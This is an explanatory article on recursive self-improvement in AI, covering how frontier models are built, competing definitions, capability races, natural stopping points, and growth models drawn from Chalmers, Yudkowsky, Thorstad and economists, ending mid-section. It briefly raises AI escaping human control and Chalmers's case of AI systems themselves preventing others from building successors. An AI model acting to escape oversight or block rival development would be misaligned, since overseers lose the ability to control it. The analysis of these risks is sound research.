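# Recursive self-improvement and whether AI capability races have a stopping point

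## What recursive self-improvement, a capability race and a stopping point are

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to making the next ones. In the strict sense, human researchers have no part in it. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. For decades, mostly philosophers and futurists discussed the idea, but by late 2026 it had appeared in stock-market filings. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, recounts in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective shareholders it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress through AI.

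The companies that build such systems also compete with one another. If each gain in capability helps to produce the next, it is unclear whether a competitor would voluntarily stop at any level of capability. The answer depends on three separate questions that people often treat as one: whether growth accelerates, whether it is bounded, and whether the competition ends. Growth could accelerate for years before reaching a limit, and rivals could keep competing for tiny gains long after growth had flattened out.

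### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Current ones are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A company builds one in stages that overlap and repeat. Researchers start with ideas, such as a different way of arranging the network or a new source of training data. Engineers turn the promising ideas into code. The team then tests them on small models, because full-size tests would tie up too many chips, and keeps the changes that help. For the training run, the company combines these changes and uses thousands of chips to adjust the weights, first on an enormous body of text and then in further rounds that reward good answers. Staff watch for crashes throughout the run. Finally, people and programs evaluate what the model can do and whether it is safe to release,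 and researchers use the results in the next round of ideas.

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) divide this work by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write code, fix bugs and keep the experiments running. The report is based on a workshop held in July 2025, when AI helped most with engineering, especially coding. That help has since grown a great deal. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase.

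OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides research into six phases from a taxonomy by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers gave more work of every kind to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of runs grew notably afterwards. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that people still do the planning, since a decision takes few words whoever makes it, but OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Favaro and Clark report much the same division at Anthropic, where people choose the problems, decide which results to trust and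 recognise dead ends.

A small case shows several of the stages. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built Nanochat, a chatbot about as capable as a leading model of 2019, and cut its training time to just over two hours on a single machine. In March 2026 he set an agent, Autoresearch, the goal of cutting it further, and the agent came up with the ideas, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Within two days the time fell to 1 hour 48 minutes, and five days later to 1 hour 39, according to an Economist article that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026). Among other changes, the agent found better starting values and widened the span of text that the model attends to. Karpathy said that none of the changes were novel, but that he had missed them.

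### Four meanings of one phrase

Whether the Nanochat episode counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, economists at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, note that everyone uses the phrase to mean some feedback from the capability of models to the improvement of models. Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, while Favaro and Clark reserve it for fully autonomous development. Whitfill and Cunningham gave up on it as a technical term.

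In its least demanding sense, recursive self-improvement just means feedback, and it is common. Ball calls this "weak recursion" and notes that smiths used iron to make more iron and that railways carried the material for new railways. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* (2026) reports a similar objection to recent experiments from Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, who says that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades. Both are right, but if the term covers ironmaking, the fact that it also applies to AI implies very little about how fast AI will improve.

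Full automation is a much stricter standard. Favaro and Clark define recursive self-improvement as "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that it does not exist yet. Ball's "strong recursion" means the same thing. In a newsletter from the same month, Clark set this "maximalist" version beside a "prosaic" one, "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves" (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define automatability as the point where AI matches human researchers at equal cost, and note that companies might keep employing people after that point because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly.

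Self-sustaining acceleration concerns the speed of progress, regardless of who does the work. Cunningham and colleagues use the term when AI is enough for "accelerating progress in AI capabilities without any growth in exogenous inputs", that is, with the number of researchers and the stock of chips held constant. This condition matters because a company that improves its models twice as fast while buying three times as many chips may owe the whole gain to the chips.

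Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion strictly, as capability going to infinity in finite time. Growth can accelerate without meeting this definition. Capability that doubles every twelve months grows exponentially, at a constant rate. If successive doublings take twelve months, then six, four, three and so on (twelve divided by the number of the doubling), the growth rate rises without limit, but capability is finite at every date because the doubling times add up to an infinite total. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (twelve months, six, three, one and a half and so on), the times add up to only twenty-four months, so capability reaches infinity in two years. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call the second of these cases a Type I growth explosion and the third Type II. Nothing physical reaches infinity, so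 a model that gives a Type II result must stop describing the world at some point before the date it gives. Many writers use "intelligence explosion" more loosely. Toner and colleagues, for example, use it to mean extremely rapid growth in what AI can do and in its effects.

None of these guarantees the next. AI could take over all AI research and progress could still slow down if each discovery is harder to make than the last. Substantial acceleration could also come before full automation, a possibility that METR (2026), reviewing a risk report by Anthropic, objected that the company had overlooked. Press accounts tend to conflate them. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing the next generation without significant human intervention, but describes it as "already entering practical application",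 which is true only of feedback.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Sparks of RSI?* wants to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for unbounded processes. Recursive self-improvement would then have no ceiling by definition, and the question would become whether such a process can exist.

### Which "self" improves

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to, which is surprisingly hard to identify. The agent Autoresearch improved the training of Nanochat, but Nanochat, a chatbot at the level of 2019, could not take over the agent's job and improve the agent in return. So neither program improved itself. When Claude writes code for the next Claude, the successor has different weights, and what improves is a product line, or perhaps the whole company, including its staff.

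The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes two meanings of the term. "Easy" self-improvement is AI researchers building other, better AI. "Hard" self-improvement is a system redesigning itself while keeping its memories and goals. Technical writing uses the term just as loosely. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same vocabulary used for systems that revise their own answers, systems that train on data they generate, and systems that do AI research.

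Salvaggio draws a more useful framing of the question from that survey: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment." For Nanochat the signal was training time, which is easy to measure. A company has no such simple measure of which line of research will matter in two years. Ball raises the same objection to evidence from "well-specified tasks", since he suspects that people very often specify them.

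Whether people inside the loop still choose the goals matters a great deal to someone worried about human control. It matters less for the study of a race, because the competitor is the company, including both its people and its models, and a company can increase its lead over its rivals while its staff make every important decision. For that purpose, the people matter mainly as a possible limit on speed.

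### Capability races and how to measure them

A capability race is a competition between companies or states in which each tries to have more capable AI than its rivals. A company that wanted only a model good enough for its customers could stop once it had one, but a company in a race also has to consider what its rivals have. Toner and colleagues expect this pressure to drive developers to automate their research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. A decision by Anthropic shows both this pressure and an effort to resist it. Around the start of December 2026, the company announced that it would wait two weeks before using any new advanced model to build successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed 60 to 90 days, and Reuters read the shorter period as a sign of commercial pressure, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper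 Ta Nea.

Two measures of AI capability are in common use. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from its results on many benchmarks (standard tests). It does not reflect abilities that none of the benchmarks test, and a ten-point gain does not correspond to any fixed amount of useful work.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. At that rate, a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, however long the model itself takes. The tests involve no human interaction or real-world consequences, according to a passage reproduced on the website Ftrain, so they do not measure how a model handles colleagues or serious mistakes. The time horizon also leaves out the cost of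 the work, for which METR has devised a separate "expenditure horizon", The Decoder reports.

### Three kinds of natural stopping point

A natural stopping point is a level of capability at which competitors would stop seeking more even if no agreement or force required them to. A pause for safety is different and may not reduce the total effort. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computing environments. OpenAI reported that, in the training work it analysed, the chips devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent over the following week, but increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop.

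A capability race would reach a technical stopping point if capability itself hit a ceiling, leaving developers nothing more to gain. Reaching the top of a single test is not enough. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software faults, went from low single digits to saturation in two years, which left almost no room for improvement on that test. Developers kept building better coding models because only the test had reached its limit, and they could move to harder ones.

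At an economic stopping point, further improvement is possible, but the next gain costs more than it is worth. In the nanochat example, if Autoresearch kept its machine busy throughout (a simplifying assumption), it used 120 hours of machine time over the last five days to cut nine minutes from each training run, so recovering that time would take 800 runs. A hobbyist should have stopped earlier, but not a company that can apply the same tricks to a far larger model. Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026) gives reasons to think that large developers face the problem too: the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance accounts for most of the difficulty in the later stages of training, and a model that predicts text more accurately may not be worth more to anyone. Competition changes the calculation, because a gain too small to please customers much may still be worth paying for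 if it keeps them from leaving for a competitor.

A race reaches a strategic stopping point when one competitor gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevent all rivals from competing further. A smaller lead is not enough. Favaro and Clark conclude that a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is", so the race would continue with a new leader. Even a decisive advantage brings only a partly "natural" stop, because the winner forces the losers to stop. The winner has no rivals left to outdo, but it may still want better medicines or weapons, so whether it continues is an economic question.

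## The argument that the race has no natural end

The argument that AI would improve itself starts with a paragraph in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often cited as 1965). Good thought that once a machine could design better machines than people can, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

People still make the inference in much the same form. Salvaggio reports that in November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and that this would lead by 2030 to AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. But Good's paragraph supports only one step, from a machine that outdoes its designers to a better machine that it can design. Good did not show how much better the new machine would be, or whether the step after that would be as large.

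### Chalmers's premises and Yudkowsky's multiplication factor

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) states the argument as premises that an opponent could deny one at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that, unless something stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build other intelligent systems, there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

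To get from AI to AI+, people need a method of making AI that they can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more accurately helps only up to a point. Machine learning seems to qualify, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

Chalmers repeats Good's reasoning for the step from AI+ to AI++. Each system designs one that is more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed margin, and enough such steps add up to superintelligence. This works only if increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems", which he calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis does not have to hold forever. If AI++ means a hundredfold increase and each generation is 10 per cent better than the last,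 49 generations are enough. The argument also works for any other ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, provided that abilities people care about rise along with it.

Chalmers names three ways the proportionality thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain and then to 2.5. Finally, more intelligent systems might not be better designers. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh on this last possibility. He objects that the argument confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Chalmers responded to 26 journal commentaries on his article in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), where he was mildly disappointed that nobody had focused on the thesis.

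In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how much better at thinking an AI becomes when it uses its own thinking to improve itself. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces through further fission. A reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

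About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and this slowed the whole reaction. If all the neutrons had been immediate and k had been the same, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar delay in a model of AI research, as the time it takes for an improvement in capability to speed up research.

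Yudkowsky describes three possible ranges for k in AI. If k is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles, because each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, a view he roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. If it is far above 1, the first AI that can profitably reinvest its own work pulls away from everyone else. He leans towards high returns, partly because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to reach *Homo erectus*, though he calls this version of the point "incredibly oversimplified". He does not estimate k and presents it as an open problem.

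He also deliberately leaves out motives and asks how fast an AI could improve if it tried to improve as fast as possible. Chalmers did consider motives and thought they were the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. He called anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others a "defeater". Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a global war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, as when people or the AI systems themselves don't want to build a successor or prevent others from building one.

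### The race version

Competition could overcome this reluctance. In a footnote, Chalmers recalls asking cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent AI+ because of its dangers. They agreed that it would not, because holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. One conversation at a military academy is weak evidence about governments, but it shows how rivalry could lead someone who would rather nobody built AI+ to build it before a rival does.

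Written out as premises, the argument for an endless race is this:

1. Each gain in capability makes a further gain possible or cheaper.
2. No attainable level of capability ends the gains.
3. At every level, what a competitor gets depends on its position relative to its rivals.
4. No competitor gains a lead that ends the contest.

Therefore, at no level does a competitor have reason to stop alone.

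"Possible or cheaper" covers two different claims. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the stricter one, in which a system has positive "recursive gain" if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. A race can continue without recursive gain, as long as further improvement is possible at a price someone will pay.

The argument as it stands leaves out the cost of each gain. A competitor's position could matter at every level of capability, and the next gain could still cost more than that position is worth. The conclusion follows only if premise 3 means that the advantage from one more gain, or the loss from letting a rival have it, exceeds the gain's cost. This is a much stronger claim than saying that companies care about their rank.

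The word "alone" also limits the conclusion. Every competitor might prefer that all of them stop, and the four premises do not rule out an agreement to do so. They also do not rule out a war or an accident that stops everyone.

### What the argument does not imply

Capability can stay below a fixed limit even if each gain enables the next. Suppose that the first gain adds 10 points to some measure of capability, and each later gain adds half as much as the one before. The gains never stop, but their total never passes 20. Walsh argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a system could likewise improve itself infinitely many times without ever more than doubling its intelligence.

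Shrinking gains do not guarantee a limit either. If the gains are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on, where each is 10 divided by its place in the sequence, the total eventually passes any number, though very slowly. It takes 4 gains to pass 20, 83 to pass 50, 12,367 to pass 100, and more than 272 million to pass 200.

The two sequences differ in how quickly the gains shrink. In the halving sequence, every gain is 0.5 times the one before, so Yudkowsky's k stays at 0.5. In the other sequence, the ratio starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.67, 0.75 and 0.8, getting closer to 1 but never reaching it. Shrinking gains are therefore not enough to show that capability has a ceiling. The first two gains, 10 and 5, are the same in both sequences, so someone who had seen only those could not tell which sequence they were in.

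Neither sequence determines whether a race would end. In the halving sequence, a competitor can always get a little further ahead, so a bounded total does not by itself give anyone a reason to stop. But the eleventh gain is only about a hundredth of a point, and whether anyone would pay for it depends on what that lead over a rival is worth. It might be worth a great deal in a winner-takes-all auction, but it is probably worth nothing to an ordinary customer choosing a chatbot.

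Competition can also be endless without recursion. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species must keep adapting just to keep up with other species that are also adapting. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. If gazelles get faster, cheetahs must get faster to catch as many as before, and this in turn favours faster gazelles. A gazelle's speed does not make it easier for its descendants to evolve more speed. The contest persists because each side's success depends on the other side, so it requires premise 3 but not premise 1.

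Ordinary product competition works the same way. A phone maker improves its cameras because its rivals are improving theirs, even though existing cameras play no part in designing new ones. AI companies could likewise race for years even if their models contributed nothing to research, as long as human researchers and additional chips kept producing gains.

Rivalry alone does not keep capability rising, however. Trees in a forest compete for light, and height helps a tree mainly if it is taller than its neighbours. But growing wood takes energy and water is hard to lift, so there is a limit to how tall trees grow. They still put energy into tall trunks, because a tree that grew less wood would end up in the shade. A capability race could end up like this too, with companies spending heavily to keep level with one another while capability barely improved.

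Recursive self-improvement is another reason to expect further gains, and it gives companies more to lose by falling behind. If having the best model today makes the next one cheaper to build, a company that falls behind loses customers this year and also has to spend more than the leader to build its next model.

### Thorstad's objections, and which premises they touch

The main philosophical reply to Good's argument is Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence is meaningful and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long period, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This claim is much stronger than premises 1 and 2, which do not concern speed.

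Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks claims like this need extraordinary evidence, and that past growth cannot provide it because fast growth often levels off. For example, a famous model published in 1960 extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

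The usual answer is to defend a weaker claim. *Rebooting the singularity* separates weak and strong versions of the hypothesis and argues that the weak one is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly drops the most extreme scenarios but still allows for dangerous changes in a short time. This concession seems reasonable, and it does not weaken the race argument. The demand for extraordinary evidence does not apply to any of the four premises, since a race can continue at an unremarkable pace.

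Thorstad's next objection does bear on premise 1. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, like fish in a pond once the easy ones have been caught. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the old rate only because of an enormous increase in money and staff. He thinks using AI researchers would not help, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

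Thorstad is probably right that the problems get harder. But progress slows only if the difficulty grows faster than the research effort, and AI could add to that effort. Suppose that each doubling of capability takes twice as much research as the one before. If the improved systems can do three times as much research per month, the next doubling takes two-thirds as long. *From Grind to Grasp* makes the point that progress can accelerate even while each step needs more work. So the objection counts against "cheaper" in premise 1, but not against "possible". The chip industry even illustrates the race argument, since companies kept paying for improvements as the price rose. Thorstad would answer that such spending is unsustainable, which is a claim about how long a race can last.

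Bottlenecks also bear on premise 1. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. New hardware also needs mines, factories and power stations, which are unlikely all to become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Yudkowsky had a partial answer to this kind of objection: a rational agent, unlike a heap of uranium, will look for ways around an obstacle. That is a reason to expect some bottlenecks to be overcome, though hardly all of them. Thorstad also overreaches slightly when he writes in his summary that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an explosion, since his examples show only that it would slow growth. A process capped at ten times its old speed still produces the next gain, so a bottleneck would threaten premise 2 only if nobody could ever get past it.

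Thorstad's most direct challenge to premise 2 is that physical constraints limit growth. Packing more transistors into a chip raises its energy use and the risk of overheating, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers had already accepted that physics sets limits, but he saw little reason to think human intelligence is near them, and he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. Their positions are fairly close, since Thorstad allows that new methods may get around some constraints and concludes that growth will slow, while Chalmers does not claim that it can go on forever. A distant limit would eventually make premise 2 false, but it would give today's competitors no reason to stop.

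Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This counts against premise 1 because it suggests that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computing power again.

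The force of the objection depends on the scale, however. Elo ratings measure chess players' strength, and as Yudkowsky notes, a fixed gap in Elo means a fixed chance of winning at any level. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent, whether both are beginners or champions. So even if growth in Elo is "merely linear", each equal gain gives a competitor the same advantage over a rival who stands still. Linear growth may reassure someone worried about superintelligence, but 200 points still help a competitor beat a rival as much as they ever did. Gaining those points takes far more computing power, though, and the question is again whether the advantage justifies it.

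Thorstad also attacks the positive case for fast growth, and these objections are stronger. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person: a small difference in ability meant that Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed what he did. Supporting even Chalmers's modest 49 generations of improvement would require evidence from much later stages. Bostrom had assumed that improvement gets easier as systems become more capable, citing the steady doubling of computing power under what he took to be roughly constant effort, but that effort rose eighteenfold.

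None of this affects premise 3, which concerns what rivals stand to gain or lose from one another. If Thorstad is right about growth, premise 4 becomes more plausible. Bostrom argued that a very fast takeoff would probably leave one project dominant, and Thorstad cites Bostrom's concession that a slower one gives others more time to compete for power. Stronger feedback in premise 1 therefore makes it harder to believe that nobody will pull decisively ahead.

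## When one gain makes the next one faster

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published a model of how discoveries lead to further discoveries. In his model, the speed of discovery depends on the amount of research labour and the existing stock of ideas. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by treating algorithmic efficiency as the stock of ideas. Efficiency rises when it takes less training compute to reach a given capability. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a leading model of 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

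Past discoveries can help or hinder the next one. Researchers have better tools, but they have already found the easiest ideas. Jones represents the net effect with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes improvements arrive 0.5 per cent faster with the same number of researchers.

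An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line because the growth rate is a year's improvement divided by the stock at the start of the year. If the stock rises by 1 per cent and the yearly improvement rises by only 0.5 per cent, the growth rate falls, even though the improvement is larger than the previous year's. Without extra researchers or chips, the growth rate rises only if each 1 per cent increase in the stock raises the yearly improvement by more than 1 per cent.

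### Three growth curves

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and e the elasticity. If labour stays constant, A improves at the rate dA/dt = A^e, in units where A and dA/dt both start at 1.

With e = 0.5, the speed is the square root of A, and the solution is A = (1 + t/2)^2. With e = 1, the speed equals A, which gives ordinary exponential growth. With e = 1.5, the solution is A = (1 − t/2)^(−2), which becomes infinite at t = 2. The table gives the time at which each curve reaches a given multiple of its starting value. If efficiency starts growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, one unit of time is about eleven months.

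| Efficiency, compared with the start | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 times | 61 | 6.9 | 1.94 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,998 | 13.8 | 1.998 |

The three curves are hard to tell apart at the first doubling but differ widely by the time they reach a thousandfold increase. With e = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. With e = 1.5, each takes about 0.7 times as long, so infinitely many doublings take two units of time in total.

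The curve with e = 0.5 is what people usually have in mind when they say that self-improvement will "fizzle out". Its growth rate falls from 100 per cent per unit of time to 50 per cent at t = 2 and to 2 per cent at t = 98. But A keeps growing and eventually passes any number, as it does for every value of e below 1. Even with e = −1, where each gain makes the next one slower, A grows without limit as the square root of 1 + 2t. Self-improvement can therefore avoid an explosion and still have no stopping point. For efficiency to hit a ceiling, the speed of improvement would have to fall to zero at some finite level, which doesn't happen for any fixed value of e.

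A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses a similar curve to argue against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If intelligence improves at a speed proportional to its own logarithm, it grows roughly like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The post calls it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns of this kind, as chess does. If so, Good was wrong about the explosion, but growth would still have no ceiling.

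Growth can continue without limit but become too slow to be worth paying for. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On the curve with e = 0.5, the first 9 points take 2 units of time, the next 9 take 4, and the next 9 take 8. Since the research staff is constant, each 9 points also cost twice as much as the previous 9. A company in this position might well stop for economic reasons while further gains were still possible.

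The infinite result for e = 1.5 also assumes that a gain speeds up research the instant it exists. In practice, a company has to train, test and deploy the better model first. Suppose this always takes six months. The speed of research during any half-year then depends only on efficiency levels reached before that half-year began. Those levels are finite, so the speed is too, and efficiency cannot become infinite on any date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. He also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at any fixed date, a possibility he thinks people have neglected. A rival growing this way would still be very hard for competitors to catch.

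### Adding AI to the research staff

The Jones model includes only human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute and helps produce new algorithms. This creates a second way for efficiency to speed up its own growth, because better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find further improvements. They call this the core feedback loop.

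The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Take some invented numbers. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up research by 1 per cent, the core loop has a strength of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The direct effect of existing ideas on new ones, the only feedback in the Jones model, comes on top of this. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

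direct feedback + (response of capability to efficiency × response of research to capability) > 1

With direct feedback of 0.3, the total here is 0.8, and growth slows in percentage terms. If AI became better at research, so that 1 per cent more capability sped up research by 1.6 per cent, the total would be 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, and growth would accelerate. The formula has no term for whether people still work in the laboratory, so growth can accelerate before research is fully automated, or fail to accelerate afterwards.

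The elasticities can also change, so progress that is accelerating now may not keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI is likely to help with some parts of model training more than others. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips uses 50 per cent of their computing power, AI can make it at most twice as efficient. A company could progress rapidly until it used up such gains, then slow down.

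The loop requires only the "narrow" capabilities that help to find better algorithms, but most customers pay for broader ones. Algorithms are often easy to test automatically, whereas good judgement in a messy business problem is not, so AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the jobs customers want done. Companies might then race ever faster to make improvements that earn them little, although Cunningham and colleagues think that progress on narrow tasks could also lead to progress on broad ones.

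### How quickly research gets harder

The simplest way to estimate the feedback is to look at how much past research has achieved. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill explain the usual measure, the returns to research, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). If doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2.

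Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With returns of 2, each doubling of efficiency means the company needs only 1.4 times as much research to keep up the old rate of progress. It has twice as much, so progress speeds up. With returns of 0.5, it would need four times as much, so progress slows down. With returns of exactly 1, the rate of progress stays the same. If twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, returns of 2 give the curve with e = 1.5, and returns of two-thirds give the curve with e = 0.5.

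*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, is the best-known evidence that research gets harder. It compares progress with research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Across these fields the direct feedback is well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more research. Sceptics such as Thorstad often cite this work to argue against an intelligence explosion.

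The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites is weaker evidence against accelerating self-improvement than it looks. The rise took 43 years, so research effort doubled about every ten years, while the number of transistors on the best chips doubled about every two. Output therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, a return of about 5. If chips had designed their own successors, and if twice the transistors had meant twice the research effort, progress would have accelerated strongly even though each advance needed more research. Neither condition held, and transistor counts are a generous measure of progress.

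*Estimating idea production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, surveys methods for measuring how research produces ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite it and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson as evidence that software progress does not sustain its own acceleration without additional feedback loops. Yet Eth and Davidson take the possibility of an explosion seriously. The two positions are consistent because direct feedback below 1 describes research by people, while Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI did the research.

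Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the speed of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers. This is a sensible way to estimate returns, but it has a serious weakness because the number of computers grew during the same years, so some of the progress may have come from extra computers rather than extra researchers. Ho and Whitfill likewise think the model has problems when applied to AI, and they call for experiments.

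*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a Forethought paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates software progress with the compute for experiments held constant and AI research labour proportional to the level of software. The simulation separates the returns to research from the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software progress becomes when companies first deploy AI that can do all the research.

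The initial speed-up can matter a great deal even if returns are too low for progress to accelerate afterwards. Suppose automation makes progress ten times faster at first, and e = 0.5. Efficiency then follows (1 + 5t)^2. Its growth rate starts falling immediately but stays above the pre-automation rate until t = 1.8, when efficiency has risen a hundredfold. If efficiency had been tripling every year before automation, the company would have made more than four years of progress in about twenty months. A rival that automated two years later could be far behind.

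### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues used data from AI companies to estimate whether the condition holds now. They expressed the condition as three factors whose product must exceed 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency.

They estimated the returns by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled every year. They assume research effort has too, because each year staff numbers at the leading companies have grown by a factor of two to three and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. That makes the returns about 1. They estimated the response of capability by comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. They assumed that better algorithms are worth as much as the compute they save, and got a value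 of about 6.5, which corresponds to the 4.5 points per doubling.

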